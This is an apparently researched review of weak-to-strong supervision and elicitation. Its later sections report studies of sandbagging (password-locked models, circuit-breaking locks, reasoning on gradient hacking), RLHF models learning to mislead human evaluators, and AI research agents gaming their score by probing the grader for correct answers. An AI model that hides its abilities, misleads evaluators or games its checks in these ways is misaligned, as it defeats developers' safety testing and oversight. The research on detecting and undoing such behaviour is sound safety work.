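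He et al. trained a small Qwen3 model on 25 problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. In 22 cases, training only made the model more certain of the answer it already preferred, right or wrong. Yet when they trained it on problems where the reward mostly favoured a wrong answer, it began to solve two other problems correctly. Becoming more certain can help on problems where the model already leans towards the right answer.

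The number of training problems strongly affected whether the model collapsed. With majority voting as the reward, the Qwen3 model stayed stable for 600 steps on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. On about 17,000 problems, even the most stable settings failed after roughly 1,000 steps. He and colleagues suggest that training on a small set changes the model's behaviour only locally, while training on a large set changes it more generally. These rewards may therefore suit brief training on a small set of target problems, but not long training.

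He and colleagues also found that models that collapse later when trained on majority-vote rewards gain more from ordinary reinforcement learning with correct rewards. This held across seven models, and the collapse test used less than a fifth as many tokens as full training. They describe the test as needing no correct answers, but it does need them, because they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of rewards match the correct ones.

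A few reliable checks can prevent much of the damage. In one study covered by Gupta and Joshi's survey, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

### Does the reasoning support the answer?

If Llama was memorising answers, its written reasoning should often fail to justify them. Rahman and colleagues tested this at several points during training by having OpenAI's o3 model grade 16 of Llama's attempts at each of eight problems. o3 scored an attempt 1 if the reasoning led coherently to the final answer, 0.5 if there were serious gaps, and 0 if the answer did not follow. The scores measure what the researchers call reasoning faithfulness, which is whether the reasoning supports the answer, even if the answer is wrong.

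In mathematics, Llama's reasoning supported its correct answers much less often than Qwen's did. This fits the memorisation explanation, because a model that has memorised an answer can give it after almost any reasoning.

When GPT-4o grouped attempts at the mathematics training problems by strategy, Llama's were more diverse than Qwen's, so trying too few approaches does not seem to explain Llama's failure. But many of Llama's attempts did not support their answers, so the variety was of little use. Among faithful attempts alone, the model that generalised best in each domain had the highest diversity.

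The evidence for faithfulness as a predictor is limited, because faithfulness alone clearly separated the models only in mathematics. In science, all the models had high faithfulness, and on graph puzzles Qwen and Llama had similar levels. The diversity score measures how evenly attempts are spread across strategies, not how many strategies there are, so 16 attempts split evenly between two strategies score as high as 16 attempts that each use a different one. Two other model judges largely agreed with o3, but the researchers checked this on a small sample from a single Qwen model.

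### Teaching Llama to reason first

Rahman and colleagues then tried to make Llama succeed by changing how they prepared it. They gave one copy of the Llama 3.2 3B base model further pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and left another as it was. They fine-tuned each on 43,500 problems in two ways, using either the finished solutions alone or the same solutions preceded by long reasoning. They then applied reinforcement learning with eight examples, majority voting, or labels of which 70% were wrong. They included the standard assistant version of the model for comparison.

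| Preparation | Eight examples | Majority voting | 70% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra pretraining, then full reasoning | Largest gains | Largest gains | Largest gains |
| Full reasoning only | Modest gains | Modest gains | No meaningful gain |
| Extra pretraining, then finished solutions | No substantial gain | No substantial gain | Modest gains |
| Finished solutions only | Flat or worse | Flat or worse | Flat or worse |
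| Standard assistant version | Flat or worse | Flat or worse | Flat or worse |

Substantial gains from eight examples or majority voting required supervised fine-tuning on full reasoning, and extra pretraining made those gains larger. Combining the two also produced the most faithful reasoning. The fine-tuning delayed saturation, as the memorisation account predicts. Its benefit came from the longer reasoning and not simply from seeing a method, since the finished solutions could also contain worked steps. Part of the benefit may also have come from the amount of text, since the full-reasoning version contained nearly four times as many tokens.

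This is a more convincing test than comparing model families, which differ in many ways. It shows that weak rewards can be enough after a model has learned to reason from reliable examples. But the 43,500 solutions with verified answers used here are a lot of good supervision, and the experiment does not show how to teach a model to reason without reliable examples. A weaker model's solutions might sometimes be an adequate substitute, but Rahman and colleagues did not test this.

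### One example, or random rewards

Two reports from 2025 seemed to show that reinforcement learning needs hardly any supervision. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on 1,209 problems.

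The problem asks for the wind speed that exerts a certain pressure on a sail. The solution is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.7, but the answer key gives 12.8. Before training, the model could usually do everything except the last step. It answered 12.7 in 58% of attempts and 12.8 in about 6%. Training therefore rewarded a slightly wrong answer that the model had given only occasionally, but the model still got better at mathematics.

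Much of the improvement had little to do with the reward. Encouraging the model to produce more varied text, with no reward, raised its score by 27.4 points. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the gains to the model learning to present its answers properly. They chose this problem after training on all 1,209 problems, although almost any problem helped unless the model rarely earned a reward on it. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one carefully chosen mathematics problem can also improve results in physics, chemistry and biology.

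Unlike Rahman and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found that test scores kept rising long after the model had mastered its one training problem. When the model trained on the sail problem, its average score over six tests rose by another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. Wang and colleagues trained for longer and explicitly encouraged varied outputs, which may explain why the results differed.

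In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models with randomly assigned rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama 3 and OLMo2 models often gained nothing from random rewards.

#### Competing explanations

Even random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, GRPO's limit on how much each update can change a word's probability. If an update can raise a probability by at most a fifth, a word at 10% can rise only to 12%, while one at 90% can approach 100% without reaching the limit. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code without running it, and random and other spurious rewards raised the frequency of this habit from 65% to over 90%.

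*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation. According to Gupta and Joshi, the paper argues that clipping has too small an effect to carry a signal, and that random rewards also improve some models outside the Qwen family. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) write in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that the paper instead attributes the gains to more accurate models producing fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce by chance.

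*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes Qwen2.5's gains from spurious rewards to contamination, meaning the test problems were in the pretraining data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a clean test, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that spurious rewards prompt Qwen2.5 to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

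Some of the reported gains may also reflect starting scores that were too low. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that the official chat format sharply lowered the Qwen base models' scores, so part of the apparent learning could be the models adjusting to the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found that scores in several reinforcement learning papers differed from those in official or standardised evaluations.

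#### What pretraining explains

Contamination cannot be the whole explanation, because Mao and colleagues also got large gains from random rewards on arithmetic problems they generated themselves. They trained saved copies of OLMo-2 7B from different stages of its development. The last stage, mid-training, uses a curated mixture of high-quality and task-focused text.

| Stage | Correct rewards | Random rewards |
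|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining | Little improvement | Little improvement |
| Late pretraining | Clear improvement | Weak effect |
| Mid-training | Clear improvement | Large gains in some runs |

A model's starting score did not predict how much it could improve. Two copies started at 3.5% accuracy, but in their best runs with correct rewards, one reached 8.5% and the other 55%.

The researchers also trained two copies of the model, one from the end of pretraining and one from early mid-training, on the same written attempts with the same random rewards. When the earlier copy had written the attempts, that copy reached at most 9.5%, while the mid-training copy rose from 13.5% to as high as 80.0%. Since the training data was identical, the difference must come from the models.

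The 80% figure comes from the best of 16 runs, though, and the average gain was only 4.5 points. The best run gained 66.5 points, while the other 15 gained less than half a point on average. A developer would need correct answers to tell which run had succeeded. Random rewards can therefore help investigate what a model is close to being able to do, as Mao and colleagues propose, but they can't replace supervision.

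These findings help reconcile the conflicting reports by explaining why the same rewards can succeed with one model and fail with another. If pretraining has not given a model the relevant skills, even correct rewards do little, in line with the theory discussed earlier. If the model has the skills but uses them unreliably, correct rewards help. If it is already close to using them well, a single example, mostly wrong labels or a lucky run of random rewards may be enough. Qwen2.5-Math, which was heavily pretrained on mathematics, is often this close, while Llama 3.2 3B moved closer only after extra preparation. These findings do not settle how random rewards work.

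### Larger models

Evidence from larger models is limited and covers only some of these findings. The pattern mostly held in Rahman and colleagues' runs on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Llama still saturated faster than Qwen, although the larger Llama transferred better to other subjects than the 3-billion-parameter one.

In the main test on much larger models, Zhu and Kang found that human labelling errors still lowered performance. They took 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries and found that 372 of the supposedly correct queries were wrong. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than when trained on corrected ones.

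He et al. suggest that larger models may also be more sensitive to errors in their own proxy rewards. When trained with majority voting, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model collapsed sooner than a 1.7-billion-parameter one, and an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama collapsed sooner than its 3-billion-parameter counterpart. However, all of these models are far smaller than current leading models.

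Of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 used a Qwen model, few used models larger than 32 billion parameters, and most were about mathematics. Rahman and colleagues list larger models as future work, so it is unknown whether saturation speed and reasoning faithfulness predict success in them, or whether they still need examples of full reasoning first. Gupta and Joshi also found no training studies of checker errors on long agentic tasks, where a reward may depend on hundreds of unchecked steps.

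## What if the model is holding back?

A model can also fail to show a skill because it is sandbagging, which means performing below its ability, either on purpose or because someone trained it to. A sandbagging model has the skill and can use it, so the failure does not come from missing knowledge, misunderstanding the task or having too little room to write. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes sandbagging from refusal, in which a model declines a request on safety grounds.

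Weak labels may do little to stop a model from holding back. For example, a model that marks proofs might be able to spot subtle gaps but mark as if it could not. A grader who misses the same gaps will label those proofs sound, as the model already does, so training on the labels will not correct the model. Methods that reinforce the model's own answers, such as the confidence loss or majority voting, should not help either, because those answers hide the skill.

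Developers worry about sandbagging partly because they test models for dangerous skills before release, and a model that sandbags would look safer than it is. Niyigaba and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Meinke and colleagues in which models deliberately underperformed without being told to, though only in controlled settings. In most studies, researchers tell or train the model to underperform, so that they know what it can do.

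### Locking a skill behind a password

The standard test model comes from *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues fine-tuned models of about 7 billion parameters on two kinds of example:

- If the prompt contained the password, the model learned to give a strong model's answer.
- If the prompt contained no password or a wrong one, it learned to give the answer of a much weaker model, usually Pythia 1B.

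The password was an ordinary sentence, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the problem. The score with the password shows what the model can do, and the score without it is what a developer would normally see. The researchers then tried to restore the skill without the password. Studies of locked models often report how much of the gap between the two scores a method closes.

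A password lock is a simple rule, but a model that sandbags for its own reasons might decide when to do so in a much more complicated way. Greenblatt and colleagues also point out that they trained their models to do the task well just before locking them, which may have made the hidden skill unusually prominent. Taylor, Black and colleagues add in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) that locked models may have no concept of themselves as underperforming. They warn that the capabilities of such models may be easier to elicit than those of models that sandbag because of their goals or reasoning.

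The amount of data needed to unlock a model also depends on how and when it acquired the lock. In a toy task, Greenblatt and colleagues found that small networks trained to be locked from the start took two to four times as much data to unlock as networks locked later by fine-tuning.

*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) provides more direct evidence that different kinds of sandbagging work differently inside a model. The researchers compared a model's activations when it answered honestly and when it sandbagged, and identified the direction in which the two differed. In eleven password-locked models, moving the activations along this direction to their honest value recovered 94% to 101% of the gap, with no further training. A direction found with school science questions also restored hidden knowledge of hazardous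 biology. But a direction taken from a model that had been told to underperform recovered about 0% of the gap in a password-locked one, so a method that defeats one kind of sandbagging may fail on another.

### What good demonstrations recover

Greenblatt and colleagues found that very few good demonstrations could undo a lock. They tested four tasks: writing code, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining what is wrong with code, and answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions. On the three tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations. Its one-letter answers contain far less information than a full solution, and a model can memorise them more easily.

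The locked model's explanations of faulty code improved quickly, but they still scored well below those it gave with the password. The model had learned this skill through reinforcement learning, and probably could not imitate the reference explanations well. When the demonstrations came from the strong model it had learned to match, its score came close to the ceiling.

Taylor and colleagues got similar results with a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. In their auditing game, one team prepared five models, some of them password-locked, and another team tried to work out which were sandbagging. Training on one correct demonstration of a test task fully restored performance on that task in both sandbagging models. The second team ran out of time to try this on one of the two, and the researchers confirmed the result for that model afterwards.

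Training also improved some models that were not holding back. One gained 10 percentage points on graduate-level science questions, and the team wrongly concluded that it was sandbagging. A large gain after training is therefore poor evidence of how much a model was holding back. On a set of hacking challenges, the model Oak gained about 35 points from one demonstration but only 13 from the password, so about 22 points must have come from something other than removing the lock. Part of the gain may also come from the method, which kept whichever version of the model scored highest on the test.

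#### When a few demonstrations are not enough

Niyigaba and colleagues instructed four models to underperform on MMLU, then fine-tuned them on four correct demonstrations. They trained the Llama model with LoRA, which adjusts a small number of added parameters, and trained all the parameters of the other three. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over five runs.

| Model | Told to underperform | After four demonstrations |
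|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 24.3 | 68.1 ± 9.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 27.3 | 63.6 ± 19.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 47.3 | 62.4 ± 7.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.5 | 74.5 ± 11.6 |

Guessing would score about 25%, so Llama's 16.5% suggests that it recognised some right answers and avoided them. The gains were large but varied between runs, so a developer who ran the training once could have badly underestimated Qwen. With 16 demonstrations, Qwen reached 73.8% and the standard deviation fell to 2.0 points.

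Fine-tuning did much worse on two password-locked Mistral models in the same study. It brought them to only 28% and 18%, while putting five solved examples in the prompt brought them to 58% and 51%. Le and colleagues, by contrast, recovered 90% to 103% of the gap by fine-tuning their eleven locked models, also on multiple-choice questions. The number of demonstrations may explain some of this difference, since Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds for such questions. Solved examples in the prompt are not a dependable alternative, because a developer of test models can train the lock to hold even when the prompt contains such examples, as Greenblatt and colleagues did for MMLU.

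Some locks are also harder to remove. Le and colleagues tested one that adds a training stage called circuit breaking, which changes the model's activations as well as its answers when the password is missing. Fine-tuning then recovered at most 19% of the gap, although the model still scored within 4 points of its original accuracy when given the password. Niyigaba and colleagues did not consistently find that this kind of lock was harder to remove. Fine-tuning brought one of their Mistral models to 58% with it, twice the score the model reached with an ordinary lock.

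### What weak demonstrations recover

A developer who needs to elicit a skill beyond human ability will not have good demonstrations of it. So Greenblatt and colleagues also trained their locked models on answers from Llama 7B, which performed better than the locked models did without the password but worse than they did with it. The trained models did better than Llama 7B, probably because they could not fully imitate its mistakes. However, they often still scored far below their level with the password, and more demonstrations did not close the gap.

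Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* explains this limit with a chess example. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on a grandmaster's games. If the model still plays worse than a grandmaster, it probably could not play that well before. If it plays like a grandmaster, it may have been able to play better all along, since the training rewarded it only for matching the games it saw. Fine-tuning brings out performance up to the level of the demonstrations, or the level the model can imitate if that is lower. Improvement beyond the demonstrations would be weak-to-strong generalization, which Redwood Research considers unsafe to rely on if a model is deliberately holding back.

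This limit mattered in practice at the time. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous skills after fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. A low score after such training would be weaker evidence that the model lacked the skill than a low score after training on expert demonstrations.

On two of the four tasks, training the locked model on a few of the weak model's answers slightly raised its accuracy, even though those answers were no better than the ones it usually gave. Greenblatt and colleagues regard this as a side effect of their locks and estimate that it explains only a small part of their main results. Still, the gain suggests that some of these locks were fragile enough for almost any further training to disturb them.

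### When reinforcement learning works alone

Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because it rewards the model's own best attempts. Greenblatt and colleagues tested a simple version called expert iteration. The locked model attempted 640 problems, and the researchers trained it on 64 of its best answers. They repeated this up to 50 times. The supervisor therefore only had to recognise good answers, not write them.

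Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance in writing code and explaining faulty code, as long as the locked model sometimes succeeded. It worked less well in mathematics, where the models had learned to imitate Pythia 1B, which could solve hardly any of the problems. When the researchers locked a model so that it produced random text without the password, reinforcement learning failed because there were no useful answers to reinforce.

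These experiments may still make reinforcement learning look better than it would be in practice. The researchers had trained the weak model to imitate the strong one, so even the locked answers were serious attempts that occasionally succeeded. A model that sandbags for other reasons might succeed less often. If the supervisor cannot reliably recognise correct answers, the model may also learn to exploit errors in the reward, as some models trained on proxy rewards did.

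### Fine-tuning first, then reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning a sandbagging model on weak demonstrations can change its behaviour but may leave it near the supervisor's level. Reinforcement learning can improve it further, but only if the model already succeeds some of the time.

Ryd and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on demonstrations from a weak supervisor, then applied reinforcement learning, in mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive coding. The combination recovered 88% to 99% of full performance, even when the supervisor was a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters. Neither step was enough alone. This is the strongest evidence so far that a weak supervisor can restore a skill that a model is withholding.

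An example with invented numbers shows why it helps to fine-tune the model before reinforcement learning. Suppose a model could solve 80% of a set of problems but solves only 0.1% while sandbagging. If it makes 16 attempts at a problem, the chance of at least one success is about 1.6% (1 − 0.999^16), so nearly all the training is wasted. Now suppose fine-tuning on a weak supervisor's solutions raises its success rate to 20%. This is still far below its ability, but the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts rises to 97% (1 − 0.8^16). Reinforcement learning can then strengthen the successful attempts, which may be better than anything the supervisor could have written.

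The demonstrations can therefore be worse than what the model is capable of, as long as they get it to make real attempts and some of those succeed. Redwood Research had suggested that rewarding better attempts could weaken the sandbagging, which would lead to still better attempts and more rewards. Cooperative models can need a similar first step, since Rahman and colleagues' Llama models learned substantially from weak rewards only after fine-tuning on written reasoning.

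Greenblatt and colleagues had already seen signs of this in 2024. They fine-tuned locked models on a few answers from Pythia 7B, a somewhat better model than the one the locked models had been trained to imitate, and then applied reinforcement learning. The models often reached high accuracy in fewer steps than with reinforcement learning alone. The method worked best when fine-tuning stopped before accuracy on held-out problems peaked. This may be because longer fine-tuning makes the model's attempts less varied and more like Pythia 7B's, leaving fewer good answers for reinforcement learning to find.

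### Training has to resemble deployment

Ryd and colleagues' result depends on the model being unable to tell training from deployment, when people use it for real work. If it can, good performance in training does not show that it will perform as well in deployment. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* requires that a model that would sandbag on the test also be likely to sandbag on the training tasks. If the model sandbags only on the test, training has no sandbagging to remove.

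Choosing the training tasks at random does not guarantee this when there are few of them. Suppose a developer has ten tasks, trains on five chosen at random and tests on the other five. If the model sandbags on only one task, there is a 50% chance that training leaves that task out. The model could then do well throughout training and still underperform on the test.

Password-locked models usually meet the requirement by design, because the password is missing from both the training and test prompts and the same lock therefore operates in both. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on one subject often carried over to others. Training on demonstrations from one area of mathematics unlocked the other areas, and a model locked on both mathematics and coding improved on both after training on only one. Training often carried over even when each subject had its own password, although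 results varied between subjects on MMLU.

Taylor and colleagues' two sandbagging models show how much this depends on the model. Cedar underperformed on many tests, and one demonstration of a graduate-level science question also raised its score on the hacking challenges by 17 points. Oak underperformed only on the hacking challenges. Training it on a different set of reasoning problems raised its score on those problems by 7 points but did not raise its hacking score. A developer who had trained Oak only on other tasks would have seen no sign that it was holding back on the hacking challenges.

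When the training and test questions do come from the same source and have known answers, there is some reason to think fine-tuning will overcome sandbagging. Hubinger argued in *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023) that a model would find it quite tricky to keep sandbagging on a task after developers had fine-tuned it on that task. A later post, *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?*, supports this with research on making models resistant to unwanted fine-tuning. Even when developers have full control over a model's training, a few hundred further steps of fine-tuning can undo the resistance they build in. The post argues that a current model should find it even harder to resist, because it has much less control over its own training. The post limits this claim to supervised fine-tuning and notes that the methods for making models resistant may improve.

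Developers often lack such questions for the work that matters most. Taylor and colleagues point out that nobody may be able to write model answers for open-ended research, and that fine-tuning a reasoning model on another model's solutions could disrupt how it reasons. Reinforcement learning avoids both problems if someone can judge the results. If nobody can, the developer has to train on tasks with checkable answers and hope that the improvement carries over, as it did for Cedar but not for Oak.

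## Do these results carry over to people supervising systems better than themselves?

Most of the experiments described so far use a small model in place of a human supervisor and involve tasks that people can do. Burns and colleagues give two reasons this may make the problem look easier than it will be. More capable systems may copy human errors more readily than current student models copy a small model's errors. They may also have skills that no person has demonstrated in writing, which could be harder to draw out.

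### Models that have learned to predict people

Pretraining gives a language model far more practice at predicting what people write, including their mistakes, than at predicting the errors of one particular small model. Burns and colleagues therefore think their results may be too optimistic. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did, but that trend could reverse when the supervisor is a person.

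Marty and colleagues' account of simplicity, in which training favours the rule that takes the fewest bits in total, suggests how much this could matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rule "mark sound proofs as sound" takes a model 10 bits to describe. Predicting the grader's marks takes 1,000 bits but saves 0.1 bits on every label, so training favours predicting the grader only after 9,900 labels. If pretraining has already taught the model how graders think, predicting the grader might take only 20 bits, and 100 labels would be enough. In such a case, small training sets and early stopping would no longer offer much protection.

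Evidence from current models is mixed. Student models barely outperformed their supervisors when every prompt contained the supervisor's label, though training with the confidence loss sometimes helped.

Human labels may already limit some models. Wen and colleagues had GPT-4o, a chat model trained extensively on human labels, choose the better reply in pairs from the Alpaca dataset. A Llama model fine-tuned on GPT-4o's choices did about as well as one fine-tuned on human choices, but scored 2.8 points lower than one fine-tuned on labels that the Llama base model had found for itself. Wen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's human training data may limit its judgement, although such a small gap between different models is weak evidence.

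A model trained with reinforcement learning can learn to cause its supervisor's mistakes, not just repeat them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compares two rewards for answering questions and writing programs, with human evaluators judging the results. Training on an imperfect reward led the evaluators to approve more answers, including more wrong ones. When the reward went only to correct answers and to programs that passed every test, the models were right more often, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. Evaluators often marked these models' answers to questions as "unsure" because the models had not learned to explain themselves convincingly.

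The standard three-run experiment cannot show this effect, because the small model writes its labels before the student's training begins, so the student cannot influence them. Burns and colleagues suggest a closer test, in which people at a third-grade level would supervise the strongest current models. If the results resembled those with small models as supervisors, it would be easier to defend using small models in place of human supervisors.

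### Skills that nobody has demonstrated

Pretraining data contain many examples of people doing the tasks in these experiments, such as answering science questions on internet forums. A student model may therefore need only a hint about which kind of human performance to reproduce. A model that surpasses people might instead have learned its skill through reinforcement learning, without seeing it demonstrated.

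Burns and colleagues removed the demonstrations in their vision experiment. The students were two image models trained on pictures alone, without category names, by a method called DINO. AlexNet labelled 40,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for image classification. The researchers trained a linear probe on each student's activations to predict these labels, then tested it on 10,000 other photographs.

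| Student | AlexNet's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling with correct labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

A model can learn to represent two photographs of otters similarly without knowing the word "otter". AlexNet's labels were wrong on more than 40% of the photographs, but they were enough to attach the right names to many groups of similar photographs. Weak supervision can therefore draw on knowledge that a model gained in pretraining without labelled answers. Prompting could not have done this, because the student models did not process text.

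However, the experiment does not test skills beyond human ability. People chose the ImageNet categories and can recognise the objects, whereas a superhuman skill might depend on distinctions that people have no names for. As in chess, the stronger student also recovered a smaller share of its gap, but the comparison is slightly imperfect because the researchers trained the stronger student's probe for 5 passes over the data and the other student's for 20.

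### An assistant trained without human labels

The largest practical test of elicitation without a human supervisor is a chat assistant that Wen and colleagues built on the Claude 4 Sonnet base model. They used a version of Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), the search for labels that a model can predict from one another:

1. They took 5,000 pairs of replies and had the base model judge which reply in each pair was more helpful, harmless and honest.
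2. They split the pairs into several parts. For each part, they fine-tuned the model on the labels of all the others and used it to relabel that part. When labels contradicted each other, they kept the one the model was most confident about. They then repeated the process.
3. They fine-tuned a reward model on the finished labels.
4. They trained the assistant by reinforcement learning against this reward model, for 250,000 episodes of mathematics, coding and following instructions.

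Wen and colleagues used fine-tuning instead of the original method's long prompts because the production examples were too long to fit together in one prompt. For comparison, they trained a second assistant the same way with production-grade human labels. A reward model based on the larger Claude 4 Opus then scored both assistants' replies to prompts from RewardBench, a test set for reward models.

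The two assistants did about equally well on average. The one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. It also learned faster, about 2.5 times as fast on chat.

This result is stronger than the reward model's accuracy would suggest. On RewardBench's labelled comparisons, the reward model trained without human labels was about 79% accurate, below the one trained on 5,000 human labels. The human-supervised reward model did clearly better on two difficult subsets, one of chat and one of mathematics, where it reached 66% while most of the others were close to chance.

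One possible reason for the difference is that another model graded the assistants. Goel and colleagues found that all nine models they tested as judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Claude 4 Opus may similarly share some preferences with the Claude model that labelled the data. Scores from human evaluators would help to settle this.

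#### Which skills need outside labels?

Wen and colleagues suspect that the assistant did worse on mathematics and coding because production-grade human labels are particularly good in those areas. Someone who runs a program or consults an answer key can supply information that the model lacks. In chat, a human label is mostly one person's opinion, and a base model trained on many opinions may predict the typical one just as well.

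This suggests that outside labels matter most when the labeller can establish something the model could not have worked out while labelling. They may also help when the model has to answer immediately, since some comparisons of long solutions need more steps than fit into one pass. Good labels are easy to get for school mathematics and short programs, but may be unavailable for research proofs and very large programs.

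Human labels were also more useful for the stronger model. ICM slightly outperformed 5,000 human labels with Claude 3.5 Haiku but did worse than them with Claude 4 Sonnet. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, an earlier post by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, describes an assistant built on Claude 3.5 Haiku that a Claude preference model preferred to its human-supervised counterpart. Perhaps only the stronger model could learn from human labels on difficult comparisons. Wen and colleagues still expect unsupervised methods to do better once models are broadly superhuman, but the results from these two models do not show that trend.

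People also still had to write the description of a good reply. The method gives them limited control over how the model interprets that description, so someone has to check that the model's interpretation matches what they meant.

### AI agents searching for better methods

If people struggle to find good ways of supervising stronger models, AI systems might find some for them. Wen and colleagues set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on this problem, and the agents reached a PGR of 0.97 on chat preferences. They worked in parallel for five days, or 800 hours in total, and cost about $18,000. Each had a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools. According to Anthropic, agents without assigned starting points soon settled on similar ideas, and their PGR was a little under three times the 0.23 that the two human researchers reached.

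Some of their methods combine ideas from earlier research. One, with a PGR of 0.93, runs contrast-consistent search on the strong model and gives more weight to weak labels that agree with the result. It then adjusts the model to give confident answers that stay the same when the order of the two replies is switched. Another favours examples whose weak labels match those of similar examples, broadly in line with Lang and colleagues' theory of well-labelled neighbours.

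As described earlier, the agents' methods did not carry over reliably to code or to a production model, Claude Sonnet 4. The agents had found what worked for one pair of small models and one kind of data.

The agents also found ways to game the score. Some trained many models that differed only in their random starting values, kept the one that scored best, and used it to train the next generation. Others extracted correct answers from the scoring system by changing a single prediction and checking the PGR. If changing the prediction from A to B raised the PGR, the correct answer had to be B. They did this for the five questions they were least sure about.

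None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. As a standard safeguard, Wen and colleagues kept a second test set with different or harder questions, where they expected shortcuts to fail. But on mathematics and code, some methods that exploited patterns in the data passed this test too. The researchers recommend testing each method on entirely new datasets.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. The researchers hid one benchmark for each behaviour from the agents, and the top method outperformed the untrained model on all ten. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers used a monitoring system to detect cheating and excluded 2.4% of 1,601 runs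 for it.

Chen and colleagues chose these problems because a benchmark can measure success on them. They contrast these problems with eliciting a model's latent knowledge, where flawed human judgement could let errors pass. Agents can search for weak-to-strong methods only on tasks with known answers, so someone then has to decide whether to trust a method on tasks without known answers.

### Detecting failure without correct answers

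When nobody knows the correct answers, a failed method can look like a successful one. Canavan and colleagues warn that a developer might use unsupervised elicitation to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways people would not notice, and discover only after a catastrophe that the method does not work.

#### Consistency checks

A developer can ask the same question in several ways and distrust answers that change. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested this on finance questions with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*. They reworded each question, translated it, reordered its options or added irrelevant text, then compared the answers. The table counts an answer as consistent if it scored at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

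| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent answers | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Inconsistent answers | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Inconsistent answers were almost six times as likely to be wrong as consistent ones, so inconsistency is a useful warning. But 60% of all the wrong answers were consistent. In most of these cases the model gave the same wrong answer every time, so requiring perfect consistency hardly helped. This kind of check finds answers the model is unsure of but misses mistaken beliefs it holds firmly.

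Consistency is even less informative about a method that trains for it. ICM removes contradictions from its labels, and contrast-consistent search penalises them, so either method can give answers that are consistent but wrong. The method described earlier that labelled all the politically liberal answers correct would have passed a consistency check.

#### Agreement between models or methods

Two models that make unrelated mistakes will seldom make the same one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

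shared error = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and their errors are uncorrelated, 4% of false claims are accepted by both. With a correlation of 0.3, that share rises to 8.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.2 would reduce it to 7.2%, while lowering both error rates to 15%, with the correlation still at 0.3, would reduce it to 6.1%.

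Choosing models from different families helped surprisingly little. Among 15 open models tested with one type of probe, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type, shared errors rose slightly even though the correlation fell. Zhang and colleagues found that their two leading models shared consistent wrong answers 3.5 times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated.

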